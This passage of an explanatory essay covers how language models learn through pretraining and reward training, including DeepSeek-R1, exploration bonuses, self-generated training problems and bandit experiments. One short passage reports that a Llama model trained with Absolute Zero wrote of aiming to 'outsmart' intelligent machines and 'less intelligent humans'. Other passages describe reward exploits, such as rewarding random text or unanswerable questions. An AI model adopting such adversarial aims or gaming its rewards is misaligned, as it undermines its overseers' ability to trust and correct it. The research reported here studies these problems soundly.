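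Turing also saw why a teacher could not rely on rewards and punishments alone. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, their number limits how much information the pupil can receive. Turing imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who was hit for every wrong guess. Picking one word out of 100,000 takes about 17 yes-or-no answers, so a 200-word poem would take about 3,400 answers if the child had no idea what came next. The machine therefore also needed what Turing called "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving it orders.

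*The Child Machine vs the World Brain* (Sammut, 2013) describes how researchers moved away from this plan. An early program, BOXES, learned to balance a pole on a cart from rewards and punishments, much as Turing had proposed. By 2013, most of the field was instead extracting patterns from huge collections of data. Sammut compared this work to H. G. Wells's "world brain", a permanent encyclopedia open to everyone. He thought the success of the data-driven work had distracted people from machines that build up knowledge through their own experiments, and suggested that the two approaches might eventually combine. Language models combine them to some extent, but they learn from collected data first and experiment only later.

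### How pretraining works

People choose the text that a language model first learns from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the text used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model made by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books, with a lot of mathematics and code. The company did not deliberately add AI-generated text, though some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

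The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and software measures its error with a number called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens in the passage, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a sentence ends with the word "boiled", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.01. The loss at that position is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. With a probability of 0.9, it would have been 0.11.

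Next, the software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. The upward push on the correct token's score is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that token.

| Probability given to the actual next token | Loss | Upward push on its score |
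|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 1.00 |

Training pushes the model hardest toward the text to which it gave the lowest probability. The planner in an earlier section gave a new lever a 1 percent chance of being good, so it never pulled the lever and never got the evidence that would have corrected its estimate. This can't happen in pretraining, because the model is shown the next token no matter how low a probability it gave that token.

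None of these steps requires the model to want anything. Training uses the model's probabilities only to compare them with the text. A planner skips information it can't use, and an agent rewarded for novelty goes wherever its predictions are poor, but a model in pretraining can't skip a passage or choose another.

This refutes the idea that a machine must seek knowledge to acquire a great deal of it. A weaker version of Zero Powers's argument still holds. People had to find things out before they could write them down, so the model's knowledge depends on human curiosity. Text also can't contain what nobody has discovered, so a machine that is to know far more than people do needs new data, whether it or someone else does the searching.

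### Rewards for answers that a program can check

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Many developers then train it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model is given a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with tests. It writes some reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if the answer is right. During this training, the model produces the text it learns from, although people still choose the questions.

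DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits how much the model can change in one step. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 answers out of 16 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87.

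If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 are right. In both cases the model learns nothing from the group about how to answer the question. For a model that answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of size G contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where (1 − p)^G is the chance that every answer fails and p^G the chance that every answer succeeds. With groups of 16, this gives:

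| Chance that one answer is right | Chance of a useful group | Average number of groups until a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

The model explores only by varying its answers at random. Nothing directs it towards approaches it has neglected, although researchers have tried adding rewards that do. A correct answer with a probability of one in a million will appear about once in 62,500 groups of 16 answers. In pretraining, a single passage containing that answer would push the model strongly towards it on the first reading.

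An untrained model would almost never earn a reward with this method. If it picked at random among 100,000 possible tokens, it would produce a particular three-token answer once in 10^15 attempts. Reward can work from the beginning where random behaviour sometimes succeeds. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and even random moves sometimes win a game. DeepSeek tried a search method inspired by AlphaZero on its language models but found it hard to scale up, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game.

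The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a right answer. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, and its chance of producing a right answer can change during training. Practice on easier questions may raise the success rate on a harder one from 0.001 to 0.01, cutting the average wait from 63 groups to 7. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for this kind of training, in which the questions get harder in stages.

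### What reward added to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers had usually trained a base model on human examples of good reasoning before giving it rewards. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers skipped that stage because they suspected that human examples might restrict what the model would try. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and told it only to write its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and for following this format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

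Its average score on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, it scored 86.7 percent. Both scores were well above the human competitors' average. Scores on tests of general knowledge changed much less.

| Test | Before reward training | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
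|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 20.1 | 30.3 |

So the model had learned most of what these exams test before it received any reward. SimpleQA is a partial exception. Training on mathematics, code and logic probably did not supply the missing facts, so the model may have become better at retrieving what it had already stored.

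Turing's point about information helps to explain the division of labour. The model produced about 5.3 million answers during reward training, so the checks for correctness gave it at most that many yes-or-no signals. That is about a quarter of one percent of the information Turing estimated was in the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. For every answer checked, the base model had already learned from about 2.8 million tokens of text. A few million signals can teach a model which of its own methods lead to right answers, but they carry too little information to teach it the contents of a library.

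During training, the model's answers also grew longer. It increasingly checked its steps, tried alternatives and wrote "wait" before going back over something. Nobody had rewarded it for any of this. Presumably, answers that included checking were right more often, so training strengthened the checking too. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simpler problems in one set of competition questions and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

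Reward did not help every base model. DeepSeek had first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and the researchers concluded that the method needs a large enough model. But size can't be the whole explanation, because they also report success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. After about 10,000 steps of reward training, it scored 22.3 percent on the AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. The text a model has learned from probably matters too. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that their own base model was pretrained on a lot of written reasoning, which allowed it to generate plausible solutions that could then be selected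 through reward.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper also compares rewarding a model with feeding it more data. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 percent on the AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reward training. Another model of the same size and family scored 72.6 percent after training on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without any rewards. At this size, copying a stronger model's discoveries worked much better than learning through rewards. But as with the robot cats in an earlier section, somebody still had to train the model being copied, and DeepSeek-R1 had learned partly by trial and error.

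### Why one model improved and another did not

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated what a base model needs before reward can improve it. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave the same reward training to two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta.

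Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. It finished at about 60 percent, while Llama reached only 30 percent.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, dividing a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before the reward training. Reward can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful answers, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

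To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained Llama on example solutions that contained them, written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reward training as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30 to 35 percent, so writing more was not enough. Examples that reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they showed the right habits, so Llama's improvement evidently depended on the habits rather than on correct solutions.

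These examples were all about Countdown, so the researchers also tried ordinary mathematical writing. They had a larger Qwen model select documents that showed the four habits and others that mostly lacked them, then rewrite both sets in the same format. They pretrained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. When later trained with reward, Llama improved about as much as the smaller Qwen model if it had been given the first set, but only a little if it had been given the second. A language model selected and rewrote the documents, but it followed the researchers' criteria, and Llama had no part in choosing its text.

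The experiment covers two small models and one game. Unlike DeepSeek's algorithm, the one used here has a second network that estimates the expected reward, so the formula for useful groups doesn't apply exactly. Within those limits, there is good evidence that the habits play a causal role, since the researchers added them separately from correct answers and extra length, and got the same result in two ways.

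The results partly support the reader of Soares's essay who defended supplied data, since written examples of exploring, including errors, helped Llama. But Gandhi and colleagues found that checking and changing course were infrequent in 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical text. Mathematicians tend to publish the proof that worked. The four habits resemble the first of Soares's three meanings of curiosity, the behaviours that help in figuring things out. Llama acquired them by imitation. When it had learned all four together, training with reward strengthened checking and changing course, which were useful in Countdown, while the other two faded.

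### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how often a model is right on its first attempt. Pass@256 is a rough measure of what it can do at all. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, one can argue that it already had the ability and that reward only made the model more reliable.

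*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reward with their base models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. The trained models did better when k was small, but often worse when k was large. Suppose a base model solves one question 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 6 percent and its average pass@256 is almost 100 percent. If training changes the two rates to 90 percent and 0.01 percent, average pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but average pass@256 drops to 51 percent, because the model now almost never answers the second question correctly. This is why many researchers describe reward as "sharpening" a model. The survey on reward modelling adds that learning from a stronger model's answers did raise pass@k, which suggests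 that supplied data can extend a model's abilities where its own trial and error does not.

A small experiment also supports sharpening, though less clearly than its title suggests. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 saved stages of reward training for OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. They also inserted errors into the model's reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers for one type of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage, with no clear trend. Another classifier scored 0.93 at telling early stages from late ones, but only at the final answer, not during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed what the model outputs but not how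 it represents mistakes.

However, pass@256 also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. The paper takes this as proof that the knowledge was already there, but a rise is closer to what we would expect if reward training had added knowledge. The rise is also tiny, equivalent to three of the 128 problems tested this way. And the paper compares only stages of reward training, so its results don't show what the model could do before that training began.

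*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable connection with reasoning in the first few stages of reward training but a clear one by the end. It presents them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch. That claim is slightly too strong, because the patterns may have existed earlier but been too weak to measure. The study also found a stable core of patterns that the base model already had and that training only amplified.

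*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem about 12 percent of the time. Whether training has sharpened old skills or created a new ability depends on whether one looks at the individual steps or the whole problem, so part of the dispute is about what to count as an ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that models in some experiments learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

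Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation that fits the evidence on both sides. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. If one answer in eight is right, the model's estimated pass@256 for that problem is already almost 100 percent, so further training on it can't add to what the model can solve and only makes it repeat the solutions it already favours and produce others less often. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

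They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. These counts are sensitive to luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.001 has a 77 percent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 23 percent chance of being solved in the next 256 even if the model hasn't changed. Stronger evidence is that training only on problems with no right answers among the eight raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests, whereas training on problems the model could already solve tended to lower it.

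Based on these results, the researchers designed a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table compares it with the group method that DeepSeek used.

| | Base model | Group method | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500, pass@256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
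| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The new method loses a little accuracy on the first attempt but keeps or extends the range of problems the model can solve. The largest gain was on the AIME 2025, a test of only 30 questions, where the model solved three more problems than the base model. On two other tests, pass@256 was almost the same as the base model's. The results cover only one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of training problems, but they show that reward does not inevitably cause the losses Yue and colleagues observed.

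The rule that a model learns nothing from a group of wrong answers depends on subtracting the group's average reward. Chen and colleagues give each wrong answer a reward of −1 and don't subtract the average, so training makes those answers less likely even when the whole group is wrong. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers probabilities of 60 and 30 percent, a third wrong answer 9 percent, and the right answer 1 percent. If training halves the first two probabilities and the others grow in proportion, the right answer rises to 5.5 percent, although the model has never produced it. If the right answer had started at one in a million, the same step would have raised it to only about five in a million, and the model would still be very unlikely to find it.

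## Language models rewarded for exploring or for setting their own exercises

A reward for correct answers strengthens a model's common correct methods more than its rare ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 40 percent of its attempts and with a diagram in 4 percent, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. In a group of 16 answers, algebra succeeds 6.4 times on average and the diagram 0.64 times, so training reinforces algebra ten times as often. About half of all groups contain no correct answer that uses a diagram. Although both methods earn the same reward when they succeed, the model uses diagrams less and less relative to algebra, and it may have nearly stopped drawing them by the time it meets a problem that needs one.

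Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, measured this narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the group method that DeepSeek used and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Between steps 120 and 260, the average score on a single attempt rose from 40.5 to 41.0 percent. The average chance of at least one right answer in many attempts (between 8 and 256, depending on the test) fell from 65.2 to 61.6 percent. (The paper prints the first of these as 65.8, but its six scores average 65.2.)

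The loss was larger in an experiment on database queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on one set of questions and then tested on a different set, called Spider. After training, the model's most probable answer was right 74.7 percent of the time, up from 69.0 percent, but the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6 to 82.9 percent.

Some researchers have tried to prevent this by adding a bonus for unusual answers. Others have had models write their own problems, so that training isn't limited to the fixed set that people supply.

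### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often a model had reasoned in a given way. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into bins, but most answers landed in the same or neighbouring bins, so the counts could not separate new reasoning from old. They then used the model's own probabilities:

surprise = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(token | question and earlier tokens)

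where T is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the loss from pretraining, applied to the model's own answer. The full reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

where r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight that changes during training. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1, so the bonus can never exceed a third of the ordinary reward if ω is 1. The table shows the result for five answers, with and without that cap.

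| Answer | Surprise | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and familiar | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Right and unusual | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and unusual | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Random tokens | 11.5 | 10.50 | −0.67 |

The last row assumes that the model picks each token at random from 100,000, which gives a surprise of ln 100,000, or 11.5. Without the cap, such random text would get almost ten times the reward of a familiar right answer. The bonus would also never shrink, because a model that had learned to write random tokens would still give each one a probability of 1 in 100,000. The agent that could change the channel on its television had the same problem. With the cap, a wrong answer always has a negative reward.

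Confident mistakes get the smallest bonus and therefore the heaviest penalty. A common alternative rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible tokens, but that bonus is the same whichever token the model then picks, so it can't single out confident mistakes.

The bonus also matters when every answer in a group is wrong, because the model would learn nothing from the plain group method. With the bonus, the more surprising wrong answers get above-average rewards, so training would move the model away from its usual mistake, though not towards the right answer in particular.

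Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The exploration bonus raised its average on four tests from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. On the AIME 2024, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent. The bonus brought no gain when it stayed at full strength throughout training. It worked best at full strength early in training and then removed abruptly, so that the model could settle on what it had found. The researchers compared four schedules for the bonus on the same tests that they used for the headline result, so 50.6 percent is probably a slight overestimate.

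With the bonus, the model also gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones throughout training, so its confidence stayed informative. In ordinary reward training, this difference was present early on but shrank and eventually disappeared.

A second version of CDE rewards disagreement instead of surprise. Some training methods have a "critic" network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model for writing answers on which the outputs disagreed. The disagreement faded as training went on, much as a count-based bonus would, and they proved that the two bonuses are equivalent in a simplified setting. Two outputs barely helped, while four or more raised the average score by about two points.

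### Estimating how often a model has reasoned this way

Zhang and colleagues got a form of counting to work in a method they call MERCI. A language model rarely writes exactly the same long answer twice, so they needed a count that treats similar passages as repeats. To get one, they used a coin-flipping method that other researchers had developed for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Each time the model reaches some point in its reasoning, software flips 20 simulated coins and records each result as 1 or −1. A second network, built from a copy of the language model, learns to predict these results from the text so far. The flips are random, so its best prediction for each coin is the average of the results it has seen for that text. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits, the results partly cancel out, and the square is 1/n on average, so a square of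 0.25 suggests about four visits. Because the network gives similar outputs for similar text, it can also estimate a count for a passage it has never seen.

The novelty of a whole answer is

√((1/L) × Σ 1/N)

where L is the answer's length, N is the estimated number of visits at each token, and the sum covers only tokens that pass a set of filters. The software then compares the answers in a group. An answer less novel than the group's average gets no bonus, and any other gets a novelty score equal to the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average. The new advantage is

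- min(A + γ × novelty score, 1.5 × A) if the old advantage A is zero or positive
- min(A + γ × novelty score, 0.5 × A) if A is negative

where γ is at most 0.4. In the earlier example of a group with 4 right answers out of 16, each right answer had an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a right answer is two standard deviations more novel than average, its advantage rises to 2.53. A wrong answer of the same novelty would rise to 0.22, but the cap holds it at −0.29, so training still makes it less likely.

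If all the answers in a group are wrong, A is zero for each of them, and so is the cap. MERCI therefore adds nothing on a question that the model always fails, though it can preserve several ways of succeeding once the model has started to succeed.

The filters keep the 30 percent of tokens with the highest estimates, discard isolated ones, and remove material irrelevant to the problem, such as meaningless repetition, rare characters, and code the model cannot run. When Zhang and colleagues left out this last filter, the model averaged 38.9 percent on a single attempt, compared with 40.5 percent with no bonus at all. This is the noise problem again, and people solved it by deciding in advance which kinds of novelty were worthless.

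With all the filters, the average on a single attempt rose to 42.2 percent. The table shows what happened over many attempts.

| | Before reward training | Group method | Group method with MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics tests, many attempts | 60.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Spider, most probable answer | 69.0 | 74.7 | 78.0 |
| Spider, 16 attempts | 94.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 |

The gains were modest. On Spider, the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the range that the model had lost in training. MERCI also raised the scores of DAPO, a stronger version of the group method, on the same mathematics tests from 42.2 to 44.9 percent on a single attempt and from 66.9 to 69.0 percent over many attempts. On a single attempt, DAPO without the bonus did about as well as the weaker group method with it, as a better learner had on the Atari games.

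### A model that writes its own problems

Both bonuses change how a model answers the questions it is given. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the model write the questions too. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s described one agent inventing questions for another to answer.

In their system, one language model both writes and solves the problems. It first writes a short program and an input. Software runs the program in Python to find the output, rejects the program if it fails or uses certain forbidden functions, and runs it again to check that the output is the same. The model then has to work out the output from the program and the input, or find an input that makes the program produce a given output. In a third kind of problem, it sees some inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python checks every answer, so the reward for solving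 a problem does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The problem-writer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, s, over several attempts:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

The reward for a problem is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of ten, s is 0.2 and the reward is 0.8. Separate penalties discourage problems that break the required format.

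Zhao and colleagues say that this rewards moderate difficulty most, which seems wrong at first, because a problem solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9 and one solved five times earns only 0.5. But a very hard problem usually goes unsolved, and then it earns nothing. If p is the true chance of solving a problem on one attempt, the average reward over n attempts is

1 − p − (1 − p)^n

With ten attempts, this gives:

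| True chance of solving the problem | Average reward for writing it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 |

The writer is rewarded most for problems the solver gets right a little less than a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, those problems become too easy, so the writer has to find harder ones.

The formula measures only how much room the solver has to improve, although Zhao and colleagues describe the method as choosing tasks that maximize learning progress. Suppose the solver succeeds on two problems 20 percent of the time. One illustrates a technique, and after practice the solver succeeds 70 percent of the time. The other scrambles a number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of five outputs will result, so practice doesn't help. A reward for learning progress would be 0.5 for the first problem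 and zero for the second. Absolute Zero gives 0.8 for both. Its check for repeatable results removes programs that behave randomly, but not repeatable programs that are too hard for the solver to follow. The simpler formula does take less computation, since it needs no second round of attempts after training to measure what the solver learned.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialized in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4 percent on programming and mathematics tests. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues report that its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people, but that model had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same model, it reached 46.8, close to but below the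 48.6 reached by training on 57,000 human-chosen mathematics problems.

The system's "zero data" refers only to this second stage. The model had already learned programming from text and code that people wrote, and it needed that knowledge to write a valid problem. The process started from one example program, which returned its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have done without it. More capable models gained more. The programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, which began far behind them, improved by 3.2.

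### When no outside program checks the answers

Python can settle only certain kinds of question. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does without a checker. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes how it trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. For each question, the software samples several answers and treats the most common one as correct. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the challenger's reward is

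1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is now the share of answers that agree with the most common one. A question earns 1 if half the answers agree, 0.4 if 80 percent do, and 0 if they all do. The challenger also pays a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

The challenger keeps up with the solver, at least for a while. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, reports that the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time it received a new set of questions.

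But the solver's answers can disagree because a question is difficult or because it can't be answered. If a question asks how long a train takes to travel 60 miles without giving its speed, the solver might assume 60 miles an hour in half its answers and something else in the rest. The challenger would then earn the maximum reward for a question with no answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a related objection, that the formula measures how uncertain the solver is but not whether the problem would improve its skill, in that case at using tools.

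In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this over time by running R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and having GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, judge samples of the questions. It judged 76.5 percent valid in the first round but only 39.5 percent in the fifth. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions with a middling level of agreement, and this filter made matters worse, because only 27.6 percent of the questions that passed it were valid. The challenger also began to repeat itself. Three types of problem made up 59.5 percent of a sample from the fifth round, and the penalty for repetition missed many of them because their wording differed.

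The solver's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 percent to 49.1 in the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. To test whether the invalid questions caused the decline, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 percent, compared with 46.5 for one trained on the original, so the invalid questions were at least part of the cause.

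Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, adds two checks. For the first, the solver learns to recognize invalid questions before the rounds begin, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The challenger then loses reward if most of the solver's responses reject a question. For the second, an unchanged copy of the original model compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the challenger gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same problem. If a fraction f of the batch matches a question in this way, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − f)^8, which is 43 percent when f is 0.1 and 6 percent when f is 0.3.

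| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Most common answer correct, on valid questions with a verified answer | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Average on seven mathematics tests | 34.6% | 51.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol both supplied the labels for training and judged the questions afterwards, which may favour R-Quest in the first row. This does not affect the test scores. R-Quest still did well even though the solver's most common answer, which training treats as correct, differed from the verified answer on nearly half of these questions.

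The validity check mattered more than the repetition check. Removing it eventually made the system collapse, while removing the repetition check caused only a mild decline. A stricter repetition check, against 16 other questions, made the problems more varied but lowered the scores. Li and colleagues suggest that it rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed. The greatest novelty did not bring the best results, just as the agents that opened the most boxes in the box experiment did not eat the most.

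R-Quest has prevented the decline, but it has not produced steady growth. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6 percent, and the next five added only 0.3 points. It also relied on a stronger model for its initial training in judging questions. *Beyond Uncertainty* tries to improve the reward without such help by running several versions of the solver and rewarding the challenger when they settle on different answers. A badly posed question might also divide the versions, so this method may still reward bad questions. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, uses no human-written questions or answers but relies on an external search environment. Something outside the model still has to distinguish good exercises from bad ones, or at least teach the model to do so.

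### What the model chooses and what it is paid for

In all these systems for writing problems, the model influences its own training data, so it is no longer force-fed data that others choose. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the reward for choosing well was the main cause of the improvement, using the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 39.8 percent before training.

| Version of Absolute Zero | Average score |
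|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| No training in writing problems | 45.4 |
| No earlier problems shown to the writer | 43.8 |

In the second version, the software asked the current model for problems but trained it only on solving them. That kept 80 percent of the improvement. Normally, the software also shows the model some of its earlier problems and tells it to write something different. The third version removed those examples, which reduced the improvement more than removing the reward did. Here, telling the model to be original helped more than rewarding it for well-chosen problems, though this is one model of one size.

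These systems are therefore weak evidence for Zero Powers's claim. A language model with no curiosity drive can choose useful exercises by following an instruction to write some. Where designers add a curiosity drive, it makes a moderate difference. Pretraining also comes first in every case, because a model that has learned nothing can't produce a good but unexpected solution or write a program that runs. The systems do show that, after pretraining, a model can keep improving for some time without people choosing its problems.

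These experiments also don't show that a model comes to value learning. Dai and colleagues got their best result by removing the exploration bonus partway through training so that the model would explore less. Absolute Zero's version of Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote disturbing things in its reasoning, including that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues sensibly take this as a reason for oversight, but a few such passages could just repeat ideas from human writing, and the passages express no interest in knowledge.

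The model also has less choice than a curious person. Software prompts it for a problem at each step, so it chooses the problem but not whether to practise. To test whether a language model would look for something to learn without being asked, researchers have to put it in a situation where it is equally free to do nothing.

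## Whether language-model agents look for information unasked

A language model becomes an agent when software called a harness lets it act. The harness describes the situation to the model, carries out the action the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The agent may gather information because its task requires it, look into something nobody asked about, or write that it loves to learn. Each can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Most of the research is about exploration that a task requires.

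### Buttons with unknown payments

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave three language models a version of the lever problem. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60 percent of the time and each of the others paid out 40 percent of the time. The model usually had 100 presses and read the results so far before each one. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout.

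With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped trying the best button after pressing it only a handful of times in more than 60 percent of its 500-press runs. A simple greedy rule, which presses each button once and then always chooses the one with the best average, fails in the same way. The best button gives no reward on its first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. When both happen, the rule never returns to the best button, because that button's average is 0 and a worse button's average will always stay above 0. This happens in about 35 percent of runs (0.4 × 0.87), before counting failures from later bad luck.

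Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt. That prompt included a hint to explore, a request to reason in writing, and the number of presses and average reward for each button instead of a list of past presses. With it, GPT-4 earned about as much as Thompson sampling. Without the summary of results, GPT-4 failed to explore well, so part of the trouble may have been keeping track of them.

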